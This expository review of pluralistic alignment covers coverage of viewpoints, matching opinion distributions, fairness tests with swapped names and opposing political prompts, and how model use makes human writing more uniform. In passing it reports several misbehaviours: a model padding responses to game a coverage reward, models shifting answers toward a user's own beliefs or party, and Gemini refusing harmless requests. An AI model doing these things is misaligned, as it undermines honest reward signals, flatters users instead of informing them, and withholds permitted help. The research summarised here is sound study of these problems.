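Only the middle policy is distributionally pluralistic, and no fixed reward can make it the only optimum. If the two-sided response has a higher reward than either one-sided response, always giving the two-sided response is the only optimum. A KL penalty allows a mixture, but the proportions then depend on the reference model, and this dependence is how preference collapse arises.

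Ordinary preference training could lead to either of the other two policies. Suppose the reward is the average approval of the residents, each of whom gives 1 to a response that argues for their own view and 0 to one that argues against it. A response arguing for the majority's view earns 0.6, and one arguing for the minority's view earns 0.4. If everyone gives the balanced response the same score, it wins only if that score is above 0.6. On a question that divides people 90 to 10, the score would have to be above 0.9, so the smaller the minority, the higher a balanced response must score to win. Sorensen and colleagues expect RLHF to encourage Overton pluralism only to the extent that users prefer it, and note that people's preference for assertive answers may work against it.

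Steering avoids the conflict because users ask for arguments for and against closing the street in different prompts, each with its own best response. If 60% of users ask for arguments in favor and 40% ask for arguments against, the responses also split 60–40, but the variation comes from the users. An operator could get the same result by adding a randomly chosen view to each prompt.

### Whether trained models gather several answers into one

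Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that the later stages of training turn a spread of answers into single balanced answers. They sampled five responses to each of 434 contested yes-or-no questions from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, and had GPT-4 classify each response as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's responses took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. The chat model's responses to a question also shared about twice as many words with one another as the base model's did, and were 11 times as long.

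To see what training had removed, Lake and colleagues asked GPT-4, for 50 open-ended questions, how much of each base response the chat response covered. The base responses with the most uncovered content tended to be unhelpful. The researchers conclude that filtering out poor content and combining the rest largely explain the apparent loss of diversity.

This is good evidence that variety across responses can fall while variety within each response rises. It is weaker evidence that no useful views disappear, because if the judge rated an unusual view as unhelpful, the loss of that view would look harmless. Covering "yes" and "no" is also a weak test for questions on which people hold many positions.

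Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, set a higher standard by asking people whether a response represents them. Their 1,208 American participants each answered three of 60 questions in their own words, rated responses from eight models, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar views. A response covers a group's view if the group's members rate it at least 4 out of 5, on average, for how well it represents them.

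The models covered 35% to 42% of the views on average. Covering exactly one view per question would have scored 17%, so the models did present more than one. Even choosing the best of the eight responses for each view would have covered only 69%. On gun control, for example, the study found six views. A response that covered only the call for stricter laws and one mixed position would score 33%, although about two-thirds of the participants held one of those two views.

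When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted each view by the number of people who held it, the average score was 48%. A model could have scored 52% by covering only the largest group every time, so balanced answers often failed to satisfy even the largest group. However, the scores for individual views are noisy. About 60 people answered each question, and they fell into seven to ten groups on average, so one person's rating could decide whether a small group counted as covered.

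A response can also seem neutral because it leaves views out. Across seven models and 15 political questions, the models that people judged less politically slanted tended to cover fewer views (r = −0.41), though a correlation of that size among seven models could easily be chance. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares responses with the separate claims people made in real discussions and finds that coverage falls when a user reveals their own belief. A model that adapts to its user's opinions can therefore reduce Overton pluralism even when nobody asked it to take a side.

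### Training for coverage with a per-response reward

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) shows that a reward can directly improve coverage. Each question had a list of at least five perspectives, written by a language model and reviewed by people. The largest part of the reward, up to 1.5 points, depended on the share of these perspectives that the response covered. Up to 0.3 points depended on how distinct the response's perspectives were from each other, and up to 0.2 on its format. Training used GRPO, but each reward depended on one response alone.

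Supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 examples, followed by this reward training, raised Qwen3-8B's coverage score from 21.0 to 47.2 out of 100. When explicitly asked for several perspectives, the untrained model scored only 27.3 and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. The gain was smaller on an automated test adapted from Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, where the trained model scored 0.43. On that test, GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 and the untrained model scored 0.34, both again when explicitly asked for several perspectives.

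Without the reward for distinctness, a smaller model raised its coverage by padding, so its responses kept getting longer during training. Adding the reward stopped this. A fixed reward can correct this problem because the repetition is visible within a single response.

### Sampling opinions in the right proportions

Evidence that later training harms distributional pluralism goes back to Santurkar and colleagues' *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared models' answers with American polls. Sorensen and colleagues report that the models became less like the public after alignment training. In their own tests, which used polls from three countries and a personality questionnaire, the base model was closer to people's answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 is a perfect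 match.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that earlier studies often mixed. In the first, models answered 59 economic questions from a Pew poll as if they were members of the public being interviewed. In the second, they stated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table shows the share of probability that would have to move to match the poll, averaged over the public as a whole and six groups within it.

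| Model | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, trained | Stated shares, base | Stated shares, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Later training made the sampled answers much worse, but improved the stated shares of two of the three models. Claude Opus 4.6 stated the shares with an error of only 0.14. Giving every option an equal share would have an error of 0.27, which makes the base models' lead in sampling less impressive. However, the base models clearly beat equal shares on a second measure, which penalizes near misses less. The trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

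A simulated citizens' panel illustrates the gap between what models can state and what they produce. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models played members of a real panel that had considered whether to resume a construction project. At the start, 57% of the real panel favored resuming, compared with 29% to 89% of the simulated members, depending on the model. After simulated deliberation, a majority favored halting the project in all six models' simulations. When asked directly, however, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming. Recalling a published result is easier than estimating an unknown one, but the simulations did not match even this result that the models could recall.

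Stated shares can score well for the wrong reason. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared a model's stated shares with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread nearly evenly over the options, and models' stated shares tend to be flatter than real opinion. Liu and colleagues also found that on 37% of the questions, the answer with the largest stated share was not the answer the model was most likely to give.

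A model can also match a whole population while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, with 80% of one and 20% of the other preferring option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall 50–50 split exactly. *SimBench* (2025) found that models had the most trouble with religious and ideological groups.

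### Training on many people's answers

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, try to restore the proportions by training models to imitate real samples. They collected more than 90 tasks, including opinion surveys, personal preferences and draws from random distributions, and trained models on part of them. Each example describes a task and then lists several outputs in random order, such as one person's answers to different questions. The model learns to predict the outputs but not the text around them. Before the first output it sees only the description, so it does best by giving each possible answer the right probability. For later outputs, it also has to adjust to the ones it has seen. Training uses the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, so the optimum is the distribution in the data.

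They applied Spectrum Tuning to base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and tested them on seven datasets held out of training. The divergence from the target distributions averaged 0.069 with Spectrum Tuning, 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the developers' instruction-tuned versions. Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. The divergence counts only valid answers, which favors the base models because they gave about half of their probability to invalid ones. The models trained with Spectrum Tuning gave over 90% of theirs to valid answers.

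When the researchers started from the instruction-tuned models instead, the average divergence was again 0.069. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't destroy what a model needs to match people's proportions. But Spectrum-Tuned models do worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on general ability tests, and they often ignore instructions such as "in five words". For now, a developer may need one model for chat and another for sampling.

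### Several rewards in place of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps rewards fixed but uses several of them, each with a weight. A set of rewards is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses to a prompt, the total weight of the rewards that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer the case for closing the street, the set is perfectly calibrated when one reward scores that case higher, with a weight of 0.6, and another scores the case against higher, with a weight of 0.4. A single reward has to score one side higher, so its squared error is at least 0.4², or 0.16.

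The developer trains a separate policy on each reward, and software picks one at random for each request, with probabilities set by the weights. Each policy can argue for the same side every time, because the software makes the random choice. For the other kinds of pluralism, the software can instead merge the policies' responses into one balanced answer or choose the policy that suits a particular user.

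The method needs the annotators' votes but not their identities. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so in practice they add one reward model at a time, training each on the errors left by the earlier ones. On four preference datasets, two to four reward models matched the votes better than any single reward model that picks a winner for each pair.

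That comparison is fair for a policy that maximizes its reward, but it understates what reward models can represent. An ordinary reward model can predict a 60–40 split, which is lost only when a policy maximizes the score. Halpern and colleagues also did not train policies in their experiments. They used the rewards to rank 100 candidate responses per prompt and found that the rankings differed. This shows that the rewards capture different preferences, but not that the resulting models would express views in the right proportions.

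Pairwise calibration also doesn't determine how many people rank each response first. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair divides people 50–50, and nobody puts B first. If all six possible rankings are equally common instead, every pair still divides people 50–50, but a third of them put B first. A pairwise calibrated set of rewards could correspond to either population, so sampling from it might produce B a third of the time or never.

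### Which form suits which use

Sampling is hard to defend when a person wants advice on a public question. Each user of the 60–40 model reads one side's case and cannot tell from it that other users are reading the opposite. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than mirroring the population's opinions. Sampling would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it is unclear whose opinions a chatbot with users around the world should match.

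A balanced answer can reduce a minority position to a sentence that its supporters don't recognize, as the low coverage scores suggest, or give a weak position more weight than it deserves. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, a popular belief can count as reasonable even if the evidence for it is poor. One of Lake and colleagues' questions is about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a plain "no" would be a better answer to it than an even-handed "both". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a response could state the support or certainty for each view. It would need to distinguish support from certainty, since 40% of the public believing something doesn't make it 40% likely to be true.

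A balanced answer with this information is the best default for someone weighing a policy or a moral choice. Someone preparing for a debate or drafting a speech needs a steerable model, because they have already chosen a side and want the best case for it. A researcher who wants to estimate poll results should ask the model directly for the share of people who would give each answer. Sampling suits researchers who need individual responses, for example to simulate people talking to each other. It also suits creative work, because no reader needs to see every possible story. Sorensen and colleagues advise against random variation in customer support, where two people who ask about the same refund should get the same answer.

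## Fairness across users as a comparison between responses

Two customers who ask about the same refund can each get a polite and plausible answer, yet only one of them gets the money. The unfairness shows only when the two answers are compared, and a per-response reward can't compare them because it scores each answer separately.

### Two users with the same question

Suppose John and Amanda have both just left school, and both like mathematics and working with people. They ask a model which careers to look into, and their messages are identical except for their names. John's list contains actuary, data analyst and sales engineer, and Amanda's contains bookkeeper, teaching assistant and bank clerk. Every job fits the description, so a judge who reads one conversation at a time might give both lists a score of 0.9. The jobs on Amanda's list pay less, but the judge doesn't know what John was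 offered.

The judge sees the names, which can make the outcome less fair. Suppose raters find each list slightly more fitting for the user who got it, so that it scores 0.91 with that user and 0.90 with the other. If the reference model gives each user each list half of the time, the optimum with a KL penalty of β = 0.01 gives the better-paid list to John 73% of the time and to Amanda 27% of the time, a gap of 46 percentage points from a score difference that few raters would notice.

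If software deleted the name before the model saw the prompt, John and Amanda would have the same probability of getting any given response, whatever reward the model was trained on. But other details, such as a school or a hobby, can reveal much the same information as a name, and users often want advice that takes into account who they are. Even with equal probabilities, the two would sometimes get different lists by chance, so a test of fair treatment needs many pairs of responses.

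### Treatment, quality and shares

People use "fairness" for at least three aims. Equal treatment means that users who differ only in some trait, such as a name, get the same distribution of responses to the same request. Equal quality means that responses are equally good on average for each group, given what its members ask. Fair shares concerns how often different kinds of people and things appear in the responses, such as what fraction of the doctors in a model's stories are women.

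A model can achieve one of these aims and fail another. A model that responds better in English than in Swahili gives Swahili speakers worse answers, even if it treats identical messages identically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that output quality varies by language. John and Amanda were not treated equally, even though their lists were equally good by the judge's standard. A model that recommends the same election candidate to every user treats all users alike but never recommends the other candidates.

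### Averages and the worst-off group

Ordinary training maximizes average reward over all users, so gains for a large group can outweigh losses for a small one. Suppose 80% of users like detailed responses and 20% like short ones, and both groups have an average reward of 0.6. A change that raises the majority's average to 0.8 and halves the minority's to 0.3 raises the overall average from 0.6 to 0.7.

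A developer could instead maximize the lowest group average:

min(J₁(π), J₂(π))

This function isn't linear. Suppose response A earns 1 from the first group and 0 from the second, and response B earns the reverse. The lower of the two groups' average rewards is 0 for a policy that always gives A or always gives B, but 0.5 for an even mixture, so no fixed reward can express the aim on its own.

With a KL penalty, a fixed reward can produce the same policy only if the developer finds the right weights for the groups. Suppose the first group is 80% of the population, the reference model gives A 80% of the time, and β = 0.1. Averaged over the population, A earns 0.8 and B earns 0.2, and the optimal policy gives A 99.9% of the time. To get an even split, the developer would have to reward A with about 0.43 and B with about 0.57, which means weighting the first group as if it were 43% of the population.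 These weights depend on β and on the reference model, so finding them generally requires checking how each group fares as the policy changes.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose a training method that does this checking. It starts with several reward models, then repeatedly assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices and retrains each model on its assigned annotators. At each step of reinforcement learning, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and trains the policy on that group's reward. Each reward model still scores one response at a time, but the choice of reward model depends on the policy's average reward for each group.

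Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result about training on a single reward learned from everyone's choices. Pooling the choices averages the groups' preferences. If the majority is 80% of the population, and 90% of the majority but only 10% of the minority prefer A, the pooled preference for A is 74%, which is wrong for both groups but much further off for the minority. The theorem gives a minimum for how far the trained model falls short of the best policy for a particular group, and this minimum is larger for groups that are smaller or have more distinctive preferences. But when groups want different things, any single policy falls short for at least one of them, including a policy trained with MaxMin-RLHF. The theorem is therefore a reason to track groups separately, but it doesn't prove that the max-min rule is the right way to combine them.

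In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated annotators with different tastes. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance. The researchers then trained Tulu 2 7B and had GPT-4 compare its responses with the original model's according to each group's tastes. The table shows the trained model's win rate, in percent, for each group. The first row lists the majority first.

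| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |

The first row shows how an average can hide a loss for the minority. On the first dataset, the trained model won about 54% of the time when groups are weighted by size, but the original model served the minority better.

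The evidence for MaxMin-RLHF itself is weaker. Its annotators were evenly divided, so the fair comparison is with the second row. Compared with that row, MaxMin-RLHF raised the lower of the two win rates by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. The test used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. The same review could satisfy both groups, so the method didn't have to trade one group's interests against the other's.

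The max-min rule also compares rewards between groups, which preference data alone can't support. Adding 5 to every Bradley–Terry reward in one group's model leaves its predictions unchanged, but can change which group counts as worst off. If no policy can help one small group much, the rule may favor a tiny gain for that group over large gains for everyone else.

### Diamond's lottery

The even split between A and B is in effect a lottery between two groups. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used such a lottery to criticize Harsanyi's case for ranking options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Suppose Ann and Ben both want something that can't be divided, and the total utility is 1 whoever gets it. A fair coin toss also has an expected total of 1, so the sum ranks all three options equally. Diamond thought the toss was better than either sure outcome because it gives both people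 a chance.

A common reply is that the outcomes need a fuller description. "Ann wins a fair toss" and "Ann gets it through favoritism" are different outcomes, and someone who cares about fairness can give the first a higher utility. The toss then has the highest expected utility, and no axiom is violated. This answers the objection to expected utility theory, but it doesn't help a per-response reward. A response that favors Ann can be word for word the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, the reward would have to depend on the probability that the policy would have favored Ben.

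Diamond's argument also relies on scarcity. If thousands of people ask a model for a plumber and two local plumbers are equally good, recommending each one half the time divides the work fairly. But career advice isn't scarce. The model can give both John and Amanda the list of better-paid careers, which is better for Amanda than having a coin toss decide which list she gets.

### Tests with users' names

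OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a large version of the comparison between John and Amanda, in which researchers varied the user's name while keeping the request the same. They had GPT-4o compare the two responses, without telling it which name went with which, and judge whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. They also used it to look for patterns across millions of real requests. On public chats, GPT-4o's judgments of gender stereotypes matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time, but agreement was lower for race and ethnicity.

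The quality of the responses didn't vary with the gender or ethnicity that a name suggested. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas with older models. The rate was highest for requests to write a story. Users with female-sounding names also got more stories with female protagonists, which some users might welcome and others might not. An individual user is unlikely to notice any of this, but at the overall rate, a million requests would produce about a thousand stereotyped differences.

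The quality result is more about equal treatment than equal quality across real groups. The test changes only the name and keeps the language, topic and wording fixed, but real groups of users may differ in all of these. The study covered mainly English, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. OpenAI has since made the test part of its standard evaluations.

### Opposing political requests

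Tests of political bias often compare responses to opposing requests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair approaching one topic from two opposing perspectives. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score, although either response might be acceptable alone.

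| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic's own model graded the pairs of responses, but GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of a sample. Human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two grading models disagreed most about Llama 4's responses. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked.

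OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a test with five questions on each of 100 topics, worded to range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, which reasons before it answers, scores each response for bias separately, and the researchers then compare the average scores. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

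Comparing the averages of separate scores can therefore reveal some unequal treatment. But the scores can miss differences between two acceptable responses, such as a thorough case for one side and a brief one for the other. They also measure the amount of bias but not its direction, so a model that leaned slightly left on every question could have the same average for all five kinds of wording.

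Per-response rewards may still help to produce even-handed models. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that fit certain traits, such as answering so that nobody could tell whether the model is conservative or liberal. If every response meets the same standard, opposing requests should get similar treatment, even though training never compares them. Claude's scores are consistent with this, but it was tested with a system prompt that asked for balance, so the results can't separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

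Scores have since stayed high. Anthropic later reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, repeats the company's figure of 99% for the Claude 5.5 models. The site also ran its own test of 36 prompt pairs, and a grading model from another company judged two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them.

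Anthropic's 2025 test used single short prompts, so it couldn't show what happens when a chatbot remembers a user's earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from an audit of 160 American users just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each participant asked ChatGPT the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much answers varied by chance.

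Turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Answers with and without memory also differed more than two answers without memory did, by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. These shifts were small and seemed to come from what the answers emphasized rather than from their sources or tone. Per-response rewards based on users' ratings might encourage such shifts if people prefer answers that favor their own party.

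### Shares in recommendations and images

A model can treat all its users equally and still recommend some people far more often than others. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a test by the research studio Convovo, which asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

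OpenAI responded that the test used its interface for developers and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. In the audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Declining to choose is also simpler than getting the shares right. An even split would treat the parties alike but ignore the merits of the candidates, and a split based on each district's past votes would favor the party already ahead.

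Google's attempt to show a fairer range of people in its Gemini app's images is an example of how such a goal can fail. In February 2024 the company stopped the app from generating images of people after it produced what Gizmodo (2024) described as historically inaccurate pictures, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

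If a developer turns this distributional goal into a rule for every image, such as "show someone from an underrepresented group", every image will include someone from such a group, even when the goal was a range of people. The rule can also misrepresent history when applied to prompts about the past. Raghavan doesn't say whether Google's tuning worked like this, and blames applying the goal to the wrong prompts. Both mistakes leave out part of the goal, which needs a target share for each kind of prompt. For example, the people in images of "someone walking a dog" should vary in ethnicity, but every image of "a white veterinarian with a dog" should show a white veterinarian.

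## From one model's narrow outputs to similar writing and ideas across many people

A model that treats all its users alike may also give them all similar responses. Whether people's own writing and ideas then become more alike also depends on whether other models give similar responses and on how much of a model's output people keep.

### Repetition within a model and similarity between models

If a model gives idea y with probability p(y), two of its responses will match with probability Σ p(y)², called the collision probability. If another model gives idea y with probability q(y), a response from the first model will match a response from the second with probability Σ p(y) q(y).

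Training can make each model's responses more alike while making the two models' responses less alike. Suppose both models start by giving idea A 40% of the time and ideas B and C 30% each. Two responses then match 34% of the time, whether they come from the same model or different ones. If training leaves the first model giving only A and the second only B, each model always repeats itself, but the two never match. If both end up giving only A, every response is the same. Mode collapse therefore makes models more alike only if they collapse onto the same answers. Shared data or raters with similar tastes give reason to expect that, but random drift during training does not.

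When one model is much more popular than the rest, people's work can become similar even if the models differ. If 60% of writers use one model and four other models have 10% each, two randomly chosen writers have a 40% chance of using the same model. If each model produced only one idea, different from the others', 40% of pairs would share an idea.

### A hundred writers and five ideas

Suppose a hundred people each write a story. On their own they have a hundred different ideas, and readers rate the stories 5 out of 10 on average. A model then gives each writer one of five ideas, with twenty writers to an idea, and every story is rated 7. A judge who reads one story at a time sees only the improvement. But 19% of pairs of stories now share an idea, and a magazine that wants ten stories with different ideas can find only five. Someone who reads ten stories at random now meets about 4.5 different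 ideas on average, instead of ten.

If half the writers keep their own ideas, under 5% of pairs match. Spreading the writers evenly over four models has a similar effect if each model suggests a different five ideas, but no effect if they all suggest the same five. But writers have no reason to turn down the better idea unless readers or editors penalize repetition.

### Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that different models give similar responses comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They filtered real conversations with GPT-4 to collect 26,070 requests with many acceptable answers. For each of 100 of these requests, they sampled 50 responses from each of more than 70 models at temperature 1, and measured similarity by the cosine between the responses' embeddings.

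Responses from a single model to a single prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, two Qwen models gave the same answer, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, wrote advertisements for an iPhone case that shared several phrases.

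Jiang and colleagues also tested how reward models score responses of similar quality. For 50 of the prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 responses, and 25 people judged each of 10 pairs of responses. The scores of six leading reward models agreed less with the average human rating when the responses were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to equally good responses, so training overvalues one of them.

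The drop in agreement is weak evidence for that conclusion. When responses have nearly equal human ratings, there is little variation to predict, so the correlation would fall even if the reward model's errors stayed the same size. A better test would measure the gaps between the reward model's scores for equally rated responses and compare them with β, the weight of the KL penalty.

### How similar responses to one prompt should be

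A similarity of 0.8 may partly reflect the topic, length and format that responses to the same prompt share. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with responses to unrelated prompts, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they offer this comparison only as a guide to the scale.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed responses from 43 of the original models using a stricter baseline, the similarity between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Some convergence remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

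Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the original study's main example, "Write a metaphor about time", whose responses appeared to form two clusters, around a river and a weaver. In the original data, 90% of responses compared time to a river and only 3% used weaving, so the models were more concentrated on one idea than the two clusters suggested, though they also produced many rare alternatives. But time was among the least varied of twelve topics the researchers tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Only human answers to the same prompt could show whether the models are narrower than people. The researchers ran a small pilot to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

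*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment on simpler tasks, in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same verbal creativity tests. On most of the tests, individual chatbots did as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's.

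A model can repeat the same details often without other models repeating them too, as character names in fiction show. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write nearly 45,000 stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. Some names recur across models, but the most common names vary with the model and the language. "Elara", for example, is typical of Google's Gemma models.

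### Experiments with writers

None of this shows what happens to people's own work. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment that does. In it, 293 people wrote an eight-sentence story after being randomly assigned to work alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories for novelty and usefulness without knowing who had used AI. Novelty included originality and rarity, while usefulness included whether the story suited its young audience and could become a published book.

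| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The similarity scores of unassisted stories spanned 8.1 points, so the increases are about a tenth of that range. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most in quality. The raters scored stories one at a time, so the average novelty rating rose even though the collection became more uniform.

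De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies comparing people's creative work with and without generative AI, and found a small increase in similarity with AI. A conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an increase of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would score higher than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

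The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A model's suggestions may matter more when fewer ideas fit the task.

### Writing style before and after ChatGPT

People can also keep their own ideas but lose some of their style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analyzed more than 880,000 texts. Most were Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers, which the researchers used to track how much the complexity of writing varied from month to month.

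Variation declined after ChatGPT's release in all three collections, but the evidence that AI caused the decline is uneven. In the abstracts, variation was already falling before the release and then fell nearly three times as fast. In the news articles, it dropped abruptly at the release, which seems too soon for widespread use to be the cause, and the estimated share of AI-written text didn't predict later changes. That share did predict changes on Reddit, but the model used the previous 20 months of data as predictors and was fitted to only 83 months, so this result is fragile.

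In a controlled test, researchers asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The variance of writing complexity fell by 21% to 50% (11% to 29% in standard deviation), while the meaning changed little. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, programs were also about six percentage points less accurate at identifying writers' personal characteristics from the rewritten texts.

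All three models are now old, and few writers accept a full rewrite of everything. The test shows what polishing does to a text, but not how much of the decline in published writing it caused.

### Chatbots and web search

People also use models to look things up, and they may all learn the same few facts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They worded a request for information about each topic in 200 ways, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their diversity score is the exponential of the entropy of these groups, which gives an effective number of different claims.

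Newer models were generally more varied than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. But all of them had less variety than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. The results contained an effective 3,110 claims per topic and GPT-5's responses 2,621, so search was 18.7% more varied than the best model. (The university's news release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), puts GPT-5 at 18.7% less varied than search, but the correct figure in that direction is 15.7%.)

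The comparison is about what a whole population might encounter, since few people read 40 pages of results. Wright and colleagues think the real gap is at least this large, because the way they equalized the samples understates how varied search results are. However, their score counts false claims as well as true ones. Smaller models scored higher than larger ones, which Wright and colleagues attribute to larger models memorizing more, but smaller models may also make more varied mistakes.

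Coverage was also uneven despite the variety. When asked in English about another country's history or public figures, models reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language edition for five of eight countries.

### How much comes from reward training

Researchers have traced very little of the similarity in people's work to reward training. The studies behind the meta-analysis compare work done with and without AI assistance, and Sourati and colleagues compare texts before and after rewriting. Neither comparison can separate the effect of rewards from the effects of everything else that goes into a model.

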